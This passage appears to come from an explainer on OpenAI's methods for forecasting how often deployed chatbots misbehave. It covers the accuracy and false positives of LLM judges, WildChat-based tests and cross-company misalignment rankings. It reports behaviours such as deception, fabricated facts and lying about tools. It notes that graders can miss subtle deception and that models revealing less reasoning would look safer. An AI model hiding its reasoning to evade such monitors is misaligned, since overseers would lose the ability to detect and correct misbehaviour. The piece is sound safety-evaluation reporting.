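Using the same grader before and after release makes the forecast and the outcome comparable, but both can still be wrong. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. False positives also matter at such low rates. After GPT-5.4's release, the graders flagged 4.6 replies per 100,000 for extremism. If they wrongly flagged 2 in every 100,000 acceptable replies, those errors would account for more than 40% of the flags.

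Sheahan describes how OpenAI tests its judges against labels from human experts. Judges based on GPT-5 were more accurate than those based on the older o3 and o1, and their severity ratings were closer to the experts'. But OpenAI deliberately included far more misbehaviour in the test set than real traffic contains, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be wrong in live use.

Some categories also require the grader to read the model's private reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model presents a claim as true after indicating in its reasoning that the claim is untrue. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, the measured rate could fall even if the behaviour remains just as common.

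OpenAI also does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Some of the most dangerous failures could be rarer than that, so the company still uses deliberate attacks to look for them.

### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

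*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the WildChat predictions in a wider comparison that included o3 were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Such predictions can separate common problems from rare ones but are too rough to show whether a new model is slightly safer. The errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations from before agents were common.

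Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published comparison based on Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were almost identical.

However, the judge was an OpenAI model comparing OpenAI's products with those of competitors, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been biased towards replies written under policies like its own. They repeated the test with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same ranking. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the repeat can't rule out a bias that OpenAI's models share.
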